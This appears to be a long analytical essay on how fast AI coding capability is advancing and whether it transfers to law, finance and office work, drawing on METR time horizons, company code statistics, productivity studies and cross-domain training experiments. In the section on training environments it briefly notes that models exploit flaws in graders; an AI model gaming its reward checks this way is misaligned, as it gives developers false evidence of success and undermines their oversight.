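In METR's November 20, 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update includes far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that call for judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful.

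The new tasks matter because the old ones were unusually tidy, with complete instructions and automatic scoring. The 2025 paper had already found that models did much worse on the messier tasks in the set. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam compares the METR trend with data that OpenAI has released on its own staff's work. He finds that the 80% horizon on that work grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The data cover only four months at one company, but they agree with Greenblatt's estimate that horizons on work inside AI companies are well below those on METR's tasks.

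A model's time horizon does not measure how much time the model saves. METR explains that to measure this, researchers would need to record how long people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking the output and coding by hand when they use a model with a given horizon. If a model fails at half of its ten-hour tasks and an engineer needs three hours to discover each failure, the average saving is much less than ten hours per task.

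### The share of code that AI writes

Company records come from real work, which is their great advantage over benchmarks. Google's figures are the best known. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* reports that AI wrote 25% of the company's new code in October 2024, 50% in fall 2025 and 75% in April 2026. Singh's *75% of all new code at Google is AI-generated, Sundar Pichai says* quotes Google's chief executive describing the code as "AI-generated and approved by engineers". That description applies whether an engineer glanced at a finished program or rewrote the instructions five times before getting something usable.

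By October 2026, Pichai was calling the share of code written by AI "meaningless" because AI now deeply influences every part of the code, according to Hindustan Times' *Sundar Pichai says AI now influences almost all code at Google*. He pointed instead to the four weeks after Google gave its engineers its new Argon model, when they submitted 30% more code changes and had to reverse a third fewer of them. These figures are more informative than a share of code because they include a sign of quality. But Mint's *Why Google CEO Sundar Pichai thinks asking 'how much code AI writes'* notes that they don't establish how much of the improvement AI caused, or whether it will last. Four weeks is also too short for some bugs to show up.

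Anthropic says it can trace more than 80% of the lines merged into its production code back to Claude, up from the low single digits before February 2025. Its leaders have also cited figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. The company considers 80% conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's work, and because the untraced lines include files that other programs generated rather than code that people wrote.

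Even a perfect count of AI-written lines would be a poor measure of how much work AI has automated. Suppose an engineer used to spend 40 hours on a feature, with 28 hours on design, testing, meetings and review, and 12 on writing 1,000 lines of code. The 800 routine lines took 4 hours, and the 200 lines of difficult logic took 8. Now AI writes the routine lines, and the engineer spends an hour instructing it and checking the result. AI has written 80% of the code, but the feature still takes 37 hours, a saving of 7.5%.

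AI can reach the same 80% without replacing any work. This happens if the engineer still writes all 1,000 lines by hand but asks AI for a 4,000-line dashboard that nobody would otherwise have built. The measure can also understate AI's contribution. If a model takes an hour to find the cause of a bug that would have taken a person two days, and then changes one line, AI's share of the code barely increases.

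A reader of the Redwood Research post mentioned earlier thought its guess of a less than twofold gain was far too low, and expected at least a fourfold gain. The reader argued that engineers at good companies are responsible for what they merge, so the quality of merged code would have to fall a great deal for the guess to be right. But in the example above, the gain is small even though quality has not fallen. The saving is larger now that AI also writes many of the difficult lines, but the rest of the job still limits it.

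### Output per engineer

The timing of Anthropic's eightfold rise in code per engineer is more informative than its size. According to Anthropic, the code merged per engineer stayed level from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude became able to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began working alone for longer. Because the growth followed changes in what the models could do, it is unlikely that engineers simply became less selective about what they merged.

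Some of the extra work is clearly useful. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Nobody would have spent that long on it, so Anthropic didn't save four years of work.

In a March 2026 Anthropic poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median answer was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) draws on several weeks of access to the company's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that the assessment includes informal polls in which employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times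 faster. METR considered these polls very weak evidence because people had answered with little thought and an individual's speedup is not the same as the company's.

### Experiments on developers' productivity

One study gives a reason to distrust such polls. In early 2025, METR had 16 experienced developers do 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. The developers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI. They had expected it to speed them up, and afterwards they still believed that it had, by about 20%. The slowdown result is now out of date because the models are much older than current ones. The misjudgment is harder to dismiss, since better models don't obviously make people better at estimating how long a task would have taken without AI.

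METR tried to repeat the experiment with newer tools and reported in February 2026 that the design was becoming unreliable. Returning developers took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and new recruits 4% less, though both estimates were uncertain enough to be consistent with no effect. Some developers no longer wanted to take part if they had to do half their tasks without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helps most on those tasks, so METR believed the real gains were larger than it had measured.

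Finishing tasks faster doesn't necessarily produce more software. In a 2026 study summarized by MIT Sloan, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. Anthropic reports that programmers and their agents saved about a billion sets of changes in 2025 on GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software projects, and were saving 275 million a week by mid-2026. At that rate, the yearly total would be 14 times as large, but the amount of useful software probably hasn't grown as much.

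Some of the missing output is probably delayed because it still needs human work. Anthropic says human code review became a bottleneck as its engineers produced more code, and that its staff now have far more new ideas and tools than the company can pursue.

### Automated and assisted parts of the job

Writing code to a clear design is largely automated at the companies that use AI most. One Anthropic employee said in 2026 that they had not written any code themselves for about five months. These companies are also increasingly automating fixes for reproducible bugs and, as the Bun translation showed, large projects with good tests. Claude is also very good at making existing programs faster. On a test that Anthropic repeats with each model, Mythos Preview made a small training program about 52 times faster, whereas a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.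 The size of the speedup depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so it is a poor guide to speedups elsewhere, but the comparison with a person is fair.

Code review is only partly automated. A Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change at Anthropic before it can merge. When the company tested this reviewer on past changes, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs that good engineers had missed and that later caused failures of its claude.ai website.

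Keeping systems running is harder to classify. When a routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs at Anthropic, an engineer gave Claude access to the machines and very little explanation. Claude found the obscure setting responsible in about two hours, while a person would have needed two or three days. Claude automated the diagnosis, but a person had noticed the problem and chosen to hand it over. On the most open-ended coding tasks that Anthropic's staff give it, Claude's success rate rose from about 26% to 76% in the six months to May 2026. However, another copy of Claude judged the results, and the kinds of tasks that staff chose to delegate may have changed.

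People still decide what to build and which design to accept, and AI assists them. According to Infobae, Anthropic's staff told METR that their work as a whole also advances mainly with AI's help rather than through fully autonomous contributions, although METR saw signs that the autonomous part would soon grow. Outsiders can't examine the basis for this very closely because, before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

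There is hardly any evidence on long-term maintenance. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 but is now about as easy for another engineer to build on as human code. But nearly all of Claude's code is less than two years old, and few people have yet had to change it after everyone who remembers why it was written that way has left.

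## Why did AI models advance faster in coding than in other knowledge work?

Programming is unusually easy to train AI models on for three reasons. A computer can test a program automatically. Programmers have published an enormous amount of their actual work, while people in most other occupations have published mainly advice and commentary. Code is also text that a model can try out within seconds. In addition, AI companies chose to concentrate on coding first, and they could do the same for law or accounting. How much coding overstates general progress depends on how much of its lead came from that choice.

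### Tests as an automatic reward

To train a model to fix bugs, a developer sets up a self-contained practice area called an environment. It contains a copy of a broken program, tools for editing and running it, and tests that fail because of the bug. In reinforcement learning, the model might make 64 attempts at the bug, and if three of them pass the tests, training makes the model more likely to repeat the steps it took in those three. The developer repeats this with thousands of other bugs, and nobody has to read the code because the tests check each attempt.

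This kind of training suits tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. Solving a sudoku, for example, takes much longer than checking a finished grid. Wei, in *Asymmetry of Verification and Verifier's Law*, calls this asymmetry one of the most important ideas in AI. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, considers "verifiability" the best predictor of which tasks AI will master. In a post that Willison (2025) quotes, he says that to practice a task, a model must be able to start over, make many attempts, and receive an automatic reward for each one. For this reason, METR (2025) expected models to do better on work that a program can score than on work that a program can't easily judge, such as writing good documentation.

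The method works only on a model that already succeeds occasionally. If all 64 attempts fail, training has no successful steps to reinforce. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry for Epoch AI's newsletter, and several wanted a model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time on a new task. Models probably reached that level in coding because they had already been trained on so much code.

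### Records of the work itself

Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, asks how far AI coding would have advanced, with today's researchers and computing power, if the internet had never existed. He guesses that progress would have been painful and required tens of billions of hours of human labor. He argues that AI companies are in this position for most kinds of work, because even where there is plenty of text about the work, hardly any of it records someone doing it.

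In Reed's example, Claude writes compelling strategy advice for the card game Dominion but isn't great at playing it, because it learned to produce advice that looks good without ever having to win. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games.

The text on GitHub, by contrast, is the programmers' work. A pull request contains the program before the change and the change itself, often with a description of the problem and a test. AI developers can remove the change and ask a model to produce it. Microsoft's AI division did this for its MAI-Thinking-1 model. *Beyond Vibe Coding* (2026) reports that the division started with 4.87 million pull requests and ended with 265,000 usable problems.

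Even code repositories are an incomplete record of how programmers work. They show the fix for a bug but rarely the failed attempts that came before it. Reinforcement learning makes up for much of that, because the model can make its own attempts and test them. In an occupation without automatic tests, gaps in the record are much harder to fill.

### Quick and realistic practice

Practice in programming also closely resembles the real work. Understanding AI's *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities* uses a robotics term, the "sim-to-real gap", for the difference between a simulation and the world it imitates. A robot can learn to walk in a simulation because the floor stays still. Learning to hammer a nail that way is much harder, because a small error in the simulated forces between hand and hammer can produce a technique that fails in reality. The gap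 is very small in programming because the rules of Python are the same in a training environment as on a company's servers, so skills that a model learns in one usually work in the other.

Software also gives quick, cheap feedback. *Utility Barriers for AI Assistance in Knowledge Work* contrasts it with biotechnology. Scientists needed only a few weeks to sequence the Covid-19 virus and design an mRNA vaccine, but testing and distributing the vaccine took far longer. The essay estimates that an AI that wrote genetic sequences as well as Claude writes code might have saved a few days.

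### A bug and a contract

Suppose the company behind the invoicing product described earlier is considering giving an AI model two problems. The product sends duplicate invoices when the clocks go back, and the firm that processes the company's card payments wants the right to raise fees at 30 days' notice.

| | Fixing the bug | Negotiating the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Millions of public code changes, many with tests | Signed contracts, but few records of offers, concessions and private limits |
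| Reward | A test confirms that one invoice goes out instead of two | No clear measure, since only the other side knows what it would have accepted |
| Delay before feedback | Seconds or minutes | Weeks for a signature, and perhaps years to learn whether a clause mattered |
| Cost of error | Almost none in training, because the model works on a copy | A bad deal or a lost supplier |

The reward is the hardest of these to supply. Rewarding the model for a signed agreement won't work, because the quickest way to get one is to concede everything. The model also can't retry the negotiation with a different opening offer, because the payment firm remembers the first.

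A developer could have a second model play the payment firm, with a secret limit on what it will accept, and score the negotiator against that limit. The negotiator would get an automatic reward and immediate feedback, and its mistakes would do no harm. But it would be learning to deal with an AI playing a role. A real payment firm may be in a hurry, misread its own contract or care about something that nobody thought to simulate. Reed thinks this problem is fundamental, because much of what people want becomes known only when they act in a real market.

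Legal work has similar problems even when nobody is negotiating. When a coding agent makes something up, the program usually fails to compile or fails a test, and the agent can correct it. A lawyer whose AI invents a precedent may not find out until a judge imposes a fine. *Utility Barriers* suggests that a legal equivalent of a coding agent would need to run a mock trial or phone a judge to get comparable feedback.

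### What AI companies chose to work on

Daniel Paleka, an AI researcher, attributes coding's lead mainly to what AI companies have tried to automate. In *Why is AI progress so much more apparent in coding* (2025), he argues that every serious company is trying to automate AI research, and that the industry is too small to have many other priorities. He says this is why coding agents were basically the only competent agents in 2025. He expects companies to automate work such as teaching and fiction writing later, but quickly, making the change more abrupt for teachers and novelists than for researchers.

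AI companies are also full of programmers, who can write training tasks, recognize bad answers and use the product all day. Reed doubts that companies can get useful data in most fields without selling to those fields first, but concedes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer for coding. Demand from other customers is large too, and coding agents may be useful well beyond software, since an agent that can write and run code can also organize files, analyze data and do many other things on a computer. In September 2025, Interconnects' *Coding as the epicenter of AI progress* described Anthropic as already fully committed to code because the market could expand so far.

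In *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says* (Kantrowitz, 2026), a manager at the data company Scale AI said that some AI companies were concentrating on coding, others on business customers and perhaps others on consumers.

Coding's lead may also look larger than it is to people who write about AI. Paleka guesses that people's sense of AI progress depends on how closely their days resemble an AI researcher's. A programmer who hands work to an agent every hour notices improvements that a teacher who uses a chatbot to draft worksheets may miss. He adds that most people who have a date in mind for AGI adjust it based on their own experience and what those around them think, and rarely start from data. If so, forecasters who program for a living will tend to mistake progress in their own work for progress in general. Paleka offers no survey to support this, but it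 is a good reason to consider forecasters' occupations when judging their forecasts.

### Whether other work can catch up

If coding leads because of features that other work lacks, progress in coding overstates general progress, and the lead should last even after companies invest elsewhere. If coding leads mainly because companies started with it, other work should improve quickly once it gets similar effort. The two explanations are hard to separate because companies chose coding partly for its features. One founder told Barber and Denain that AI companies look for work that is valuable and quantifiable. But in 2025 and 2026, AI companies began to invest seriously in other office work, which allows a rough test.

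In theory, much other knowledge work seems almost as suitable for reinforcement learning as programming. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026, *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*) had AI models rate how feasible it would be to train a model this way on each of 17,951 tasks from 894 US occupations. Tasks that need a physical body scored zero. The models rated the rest from 1 to 10 on eight criteria, including whether a computer can check the result, how cheaply developers can simulate the setting and how often feedback arrives. On the final scale of 0 to 100, computer and mathematical occupations averaged 56.1, office and administrative support 53.2, and business and finance 50.4. Data entry keyers ranked first, followed by proofreaders and payroll clerks.

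Differences this small could hardly explain coding's lead, so they seem to favor the view that companies simply started with coding. But the index is an average, so a task can score well despite a weakness that would make training impossible. A task rated 2 for checking and 9 on everything else would score 79, higher than any occupation in the study. Checking was one of the two criteria with the lowest ratings. The study's ratings also all come from AI models, and it has not yet compared them with actual automation.

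### Training environments for law, finance and office work

Companies now build environments for all these fields. Barber and Denain describe working copies of Excel and of the Bloomberg terminal, which supplies financial data to traders. In the Excel copy, a model might have to turn raw sales figures into a table of revenue by region, which a program then checks against a correct table.

When a task has no single correct answer, experts write a rubric, a list of what a grader should reward. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* gives the example of a data company that copies PowerPoint and hires management consultants and designers to define what makes a good set of slides. Some environments are much more elaborate. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, which summarizes a report in The Atlantic, describes an invented pillow company with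 office gossip and an invented wrongful-death lawsuit with more than 100 documents.

AI companies are also trying to collect the records that Reed says are missing. Liberal.gr's *Η OpenAI ζητά από συνεργάτες να ανεβάζουν πραγματική εργασία* cites a Wired report that OpenAI asked contractors to upload real documents and spreadsheets from their past and current jobs. Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink note that Meta has begun to capture its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements.

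For some work, replacing the missing records looks affordable. Barber and Denain's interviewees said most training tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to commission. Microsoft extracted 265,000 tasks from GitHub, and commissioning that many at those prices would cost between $53 million and $530 million. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments in a year. Mechanize, a startup that builds environments, estimates that training on a task uses about $2,400 of computing power, so even a free task from GitHub is expensive to use.

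However, AI developers can't buy tasks that nobody knows how to grade. Even gradable tasks are difficult to use because models exploit flaws in the grader, and fixing the grader takes many rounds. Interviewees also said it was hard to produce more tasks without lowering their quality.

Test results suggest that models can improve quickly at document work, at least. On OpenAI's GDPval tasks, the best score rose from 47.6% to more than 85% in about a year, according to Understanding AI. Most of these tasks have nothing like a software test, so fast progress evidently doesn't require one. It is unclear from the scores how much the new environments contributed, because models were improving in other ways too. In GDPval, a model produces one document from others, whereas lawyers and architects also have to deal with people. For that reason, Understanding AI doubts that AI agents will take over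 such professions in 2027 as they did programming in 2026.

Better models may make more work checkable. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) predicts that people will publish documents with checklists on which several AI models confirm, for example, that the facts are accurate and the argument is consistent. A model that could do this reliably could also supply rewards in training. It might confirm that every case cited in a legal brief exists, but predicting whether the brief will persuade a judge would be harder.

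### Mathematics and prose

Mathematics helps separate the causes because it shares only some of coding's advantages. Four years ago, models struggled with basic arithmetic, and this year they have solved some of the field's hardest problems. As with code, a computer can check the work, because many problems have a single right answer and whole proofs can be verified in Lean, a language for writing proofs precisely. But very few people gain directly from better theoretical mathematics, as Interconnects points out, so customer demand probably doesn't explain the progress.

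Mathematicians had not left ideal records either, since published proofs usually omit the wrong turns. AI companies paid people to supply what was missing. *Training large language models on my loved ones' data*, by circe, describes a student who took such work at an advertised $50 an hour. He set a model a problem, corrected the first wrong line in its reasoning and let it continue, typically making up to three or four corrections per problem. Because companies also spent heavily on mathematics, it doesn't show that models improve wherever a computer can check the answer. It does suggest that, when answers are checkable, companies can make up for poor records by paying for better ones.

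Models have trained on vast numbers of novels and essays, which are finished work rather than partial records of it, and chatbots with hundreds of millions of users gave companies strong reason to improve the models' prose. But no automatic test can tell whether a page is good. Interconnects wrote in September 2025 that the quality of models' prose had leveled off while their coding kept improving. That is one writer's impression and more than a year old, but it suggests that automatic checking contributed more to coding's lead than good training data or paying customers did.

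### How long other work might lag

Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, model how a head start in one kind of work, such as coding, could affect the rest of the economy. In their model, doing a task produces data that makes AI better at it, and some of that data also helps with related tasks. If tasks share no data, AI eventually takes over all of them as long as σ ≤ 1/η. Here σ measures how easily the output of one task can replace that of another, and η measures how strongly extra data raises AI's productivity. Above that threshold, investment can keep going to tasks that already have plenty of data, and people may continue doing some of the other tasks indefinitely.

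The outcome changes if data from each task can help with every other task, even if only through a long chain of intermediate tasks. AI then takes over nearly all tasks in the long run, whatever the values of σ and η. But AI may first advance much faster in a core of data-rich tasks, while the rest of the economy still depends on human labor. If coding is part of that core, how long it takes to automate the remaining tasks depends heavily on how much of what models learn from coding is useful for other work.

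## Does a model that improves at coding improve at other work?

Newer AI models usually beat older ones at both fixing bugs and drafting contracts. Companies may be making each generation better at everything, so coding and legal scores rise together without either affecting the other. Or practice at programming may teach a model something it can use on contracts. Extra training on code alone would make a model better at legal work only if that practice transfers. Even without transfer, it could make the model more useful to a law firm, but only for work that a program can do, such as checking 400 contracts for a missing clause.

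### Scores that rise together

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 39 benchmarks into a single number that predicts a model's score on each benchmark quite well. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* uses principal-component analysis to measure how much the scores have in common. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that accounts for the most variation among models, then a second weighted sum, uncorrelated with the first, that accounts for the most remaining variation, and so on.

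The first component accounts for about half of the variance. Its weights are all positive and fairly similar: 0.30 for graduate-level science questions, 0.29 for a test of programming in several languages, 0.28 for contest mathematics and 0.23 for SWE-bench Verified. A model that does well on one of these usually does well on the others.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations* takes a simpler approach and compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the same models. The median correlation is 0.73, where 1 would mean identical rankings. It is 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as coding or mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. (One passage on the page swaps these two figures, but they are close either way.)

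The second component is only borderline significant, but it is more relevant to coding. Compared with other models of the same general level, those that score high on it are unusually good at using a computer and doing simulated office work, and unusually bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest-scoring models were all Claude models. Anthropic had concentrated on coding agents, but this did not also make its models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

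The analysis can't show why one component dominates. In what Epoch AI calls the "deep" explanation, models have a single underlying ability, and raising it improves everything they do. In the "contingent" explanation, developers improve each ability separately because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both cases. Epoch AI treats Claude's profile as weak evidence for the contingent explanation. If that is right, coding and other abilities will keep improving together only while companies keep investing in all of them.

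Other analyses disagree on the number of factors. According to the *ADELE technical blog*, one study from 2023 found three (reasoning, comprehension and language modeling) and another found only one. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* tries four skill scales instead of Epoch's one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people but hard for AI models.

Coding scores can also be correlated with other scores across successive models even when training a model in coding doesn't improve its other work. Suppose a company releases four models, each larger than the last, that score 20, 40, 60 and 80 on a coding test and the same on a test of contract law. Extra coding training then raises the fourth model's coding score to 90 but leaves its legal score at 80. Across all five models, the correlation between the two scores is still 0.99.

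Real benchmark data have this problem because they often cover many years. Epoch AI notes that METR's time horizons cover models from 2019 to 2025, and that models released so far apart will rank similarly on almost any test. Models released within a few months of each other give a better comparison, but there are fewer of them.

The same caution applies to comparisons with human intelligence. Psychologists infer general intelligence from correlations among many people's scores on different tests. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) applies this idea to 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, treating each as a test-taker. But many model releases are improved versions of earlier ones, unlike the people who take an intelligence test.

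Greg Burnham, who leads Epoch AI's benchmarking team, suggested on the Epoch AI podcast that a better test would be to keep two very different benchmarks hidden, one of dull office temp work and one of new video games, and see whether models improve on both at the same time. He admitted that even this could fail, because a company might happen to buy a training environment that resembles one of the hidden tests.

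### Time horizons outside software

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examines whether the rapid growth in models' time horizons on software tasks was unusual. METR took nine existing benchmarks, estimated how long their tasks take people, and fitted a curve similar to the one it uses for software. In early 2025, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and programming, and these horizons were doubling every two to six months. So coding was typical of intellectual tasks with definite answers.

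Horizons for using a computer through its screen or a web browser were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning, although they were growing at a similar rate. If horizons double every four months, a fiftyfold gap amounts to a lag of about 23 months, which agrees with METR's description of computer use as about two years behind. Self-driving horizons grew much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months.

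METR warns that these estimates are noisy. Many of the benchmarks had no measured human times, and OSWorld was the only one in its domain. Nearly all the benchmarks were also cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to train for. The two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and the benchmarks hardly test the main skills of either. On its tracker of time horizons, METR still refers readers to this comparison for work outside software, and says it expects horizons on economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

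In some domains, a time horizon (the task length at which a model fails half the time) means very little. For example, METR found that the length of a video barely affects whether a model can answer a question about it. METR leaves a benchmark out of its main analysis if, for most models, doubling the length of a task multiplies the odds of failure by less than 1.28. On METR's software tasks, the figure is about 1.8.

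Office work may fall below that cutoff. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) had experienced workers rate AI answers to about 12,000 examples of tasks from the US government's catalog of occupations. A rating of at least 7 out of 9 meant that a manager would accept the answer without edits. Across 41 models, 60% of answers reached that level. The share ranged from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in installation, maintenance and repair, where the study covered tasks such as paperwork but no purely physical ones. A tenfold increase in a task's length lowered the acceptance rate by only about 6.6 percentage points, so doubling the length multiplied the odds of failure by about 1.09.

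With a curve this flat, a small improvement in success rate looks like a large gain in time horizon. Mertens and colleagues calculate that the length of tasks models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, about as fast as in METR's software series. But each doubling corresponded to a rise of only about two percentage points in the success rate on tasks of a fixed length. The best models' acceptance rate on tasks that take people an hour and a half rose from about 60% in spring 2024 to just over 70% in summer 2025. A forecaster who compared only the doubling times might think that office work was improving as much as coding.

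The survey does show broad improvement, with newer models doing better on both short and long tasks. But it has its own biases. It included tasks based on GPT-4's estimates of whether AI could save time on them, and a worker reading a plausible answer may miss an error that would matter on the job. The survey also doesn't show whether training on code contributed to the improvement.

### Experiments that train on one subject and test on another

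Researchers can test for transfer directly by using reinforcement learning to train copies of one model on different subjects, then testing every copy on all of those subjects. Most published experiments of this kind use small open models. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), Li, Pan and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters, on 12,000 programming problems. One was a base version, which had learned only to continue text, and the other had been trained further to follow instructions. The table gives both versions' scores on mathematics and logic puzzles, in percent.

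| Test | Base version, before → after | Instruction-trained version, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics problems) | 56.4 → 50.8 | 69.0 → 72.0 |
| AIME24 (contest mathematics) | 10.0 → 6.7 | 13.3 → 16.7 |
| CountDown (arithmetic puzzles) | 1.1 → 0.0 | 24.4 → 22.6 |
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 17.9 → 13.9 | 10.1 → 17.6 |
| Zebra (logic puzzles) | 0.3 → 31.2 | 31.5 → 32.1 |

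Programming practice mostly helped the instruction-trained version and mostly hurt the base version. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so each change in that row amounts to a single problem. Li and colleagues found that the base version had picked up rigid habits from the code problems and often wrote its answers in a form that the scoring program could not read. The base version's large gain on the Zebra puzzles may come from learning to present answers properly rather than from better reasoning, since it ended almost exactly where the instruction-trained version had started. The instruction-trained version's gains of three points in mathematics and seven on Knights and Knaves are more convincing.

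Those tests are all fairly close to programming. In *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) also tested more distant subjects. They trained one copy of an even smaller model on mathematics, one on code, and one on questions from other subjects that call for knowledge and interpretation, using 40,000 problems for each. They tested the copies on 16 benchmarks, including some in law, finance and medicine. Training on code helped with mathematics, and training on mathematics helped with code, but neither helped with the professional subjects. The pattern held when they changed the training algorithm, trained for longer or started from a different model.

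Transfer in the other direction worked better. The copy trained on knowledge and interpretation improved at mathematics and code, which counts against using progress in coding to judge progress in law.

Hu and colleagues also compared 18 existing models with the versions their developers had started from. On average, reinforcement learning raised scores by 2.87 points in the subjects it covered and lowered them by 3.19 points in others. Results varied widely between models, and one coding model gained 30 points in its own field and lost 23 outside it. A loss that large may partly reflect the kind of formatting trouble that Li and colleagues saw.

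How much a model gains from training in another subject seems to depend on the subject being tested. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained models on 3,000 problems from one of six subjects at a time. The models improved at mathematics, code and science even when the training problems came from another subject. They improved very little at logic puzzles, questions about tables and predicting what a program will do unless they trained on those tasks directly. The result for predicting what a program will do is surprising, because practice at writing programs might be expected to help.

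Cheng and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from the models' initial training, which included a lot of mathematics, code and science. In those subjects, almost any further practice at reasoning seems to draw out knowledge the model already has. In subjects the model had seen less of, it had to learn something new. If they are right, practice at coding should help least with work that people rarely write down, which includes much of what happens in offices. Training on other subjects also raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones. Specializing by switching to harder mathematics problems raised contest mathematics scores by 5.9 points but lowered scores on a simple programming test by 9.2 points.

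Some studies find more transfer between subjects. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), a model trained on games improved by 21.8% on algebra, even though it remained poor at the games. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tests 12 combinations of training subject and test subject and finds improvement in nine, measured by statistical bounds on how well a model will do on new problems rather than by plain scores. Training on mathematics helped by far the most, raising the bound for general questions by 25.9 points, but the paper describes transfer from the other subjects as neutral or negative.

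These experiments all train models on short problems. Coding agents work through dozens or hundreds of steps, so they might learn more general habits, such as checking their progress and recovering from mistakes. *Rufus-Air* (2026) provides a small test of this idea. It took a model that already worked as a general agent and trained it further on about 4,000 software tasks. The model's scores on agentic coding rose by about one and a half to two points, while its scores fell by 0.2 points on contest mathematics and 0.48 on instruction-following. Both declines are negligible, but the model already scored 88% and 96% on those two tests, so it had little room to improve.

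*Cross-Benchmark Generalization in Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) describes the reverse experiment. Training a model on long tasks in areas such as finance and shopping, with no software engineering, raised its software engineering scores. This is decent evidence that working through long tasks with tools is partly a general skill. It does not show that coding is the best way to train this skill, or that training on coding would help as much with finance.

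The models in these experiments are much smaller than commercial ones, and AI companies train on far more problems. Larger models may well transfer more of what they learn from coding to other work. But when Cheng and colleagues repeated their experiment on a model more than four times as large, the pattern was much the same. So far, the evidence is mixed on whether coding practice improves a model's reasoning in related technical subjects, and there is hardly any evidence that it makes a model better at law or medicine.

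### Programs as a way to do office work

A model that gets better at coding can become more useful to a bookkeeper without understanding bookkeeping any better. Suppose the invoicing company from earlier has to match 3,000 bank payments to its invoices. A coding agent can write a program that compares amounts, dates and names, and match perhaps 2,900 of them in a few minutes. A person still has to resolve the rest, for example by phoning a customer who paid three invoices at once and deducted money for a broken tap.

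Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, argued in Interconnects in September 2025 that coding agents would lead to general agents of this kind. He expected people to give agents access to all their digital work and eventually return to a simple chat window, checking the code only when they wanted to know what was happening. He expected full autonomy to come first for scripts, websites and data analysis, where coding models already worked almost flawlessly.

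Lambert's own examples are modest. He had agents move his personal website to a new system and collect all his articles, about 400,000 tokens of text (a token is a word or part of a word), so that the agents could search them as editorial assistants. While he was writing the essay, an agent found a useful quotation from an old interview. He called this use "very underbaked". He also saw large differences between coding products that ran the same model, so accountants may not benefit in the same way until somebody builds equally good software for them.

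An experiment supports part of his argument. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Integrated Interleaved Thinking towards Cross-Domain Generalization* (2025) describes training a small model to solve mathematics problems by running code. The trained model also did better on questions about physics, biology, business and philosophy, and gave shorter answers. The paper attributes this to habits of tool use that don't depend on the subject, which would mean the model got better at biology questions without learning more biology.

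Computer-use benchmarks are a tougher test because they contain ordinary chores. OSWorld, the best known, tests whether a model can complete tasks in desktop programs, such as changing a setting or editing a document. *Where's my ten minute AGI?* reports that people completed about 73% of the tasks and took a median of 112 seconds, while the best systems of 2025 completed a little over 40%. Models could by then do many programming tasks that took people an hour, but this coding ability had not turned into a general ability to operate a computer.

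Models had short time horizons on OSWorld partly because they clicked inaccurately. METR cites the OSWorld paper's finding that inaccurate mouse clicks caused 75% of the failures examined. But horizons were similarly short on WebArena, where models can read a web page's underlying structure as text, so inaccurate clicks can't be the whole explanation.

These results are more than a year old, and they weaken Lambert's argument less than they seem to, because an agent with direct access to a company's files can often work without using the screen. It still needs the screen when a web form is the only way into a supplier's system. Epoch AI's second component also fits his view, since Claude models were better at computer use than their general ability would predict. But Anthropic may have trained them for that directly, so their coding skill may not be the cause.

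### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

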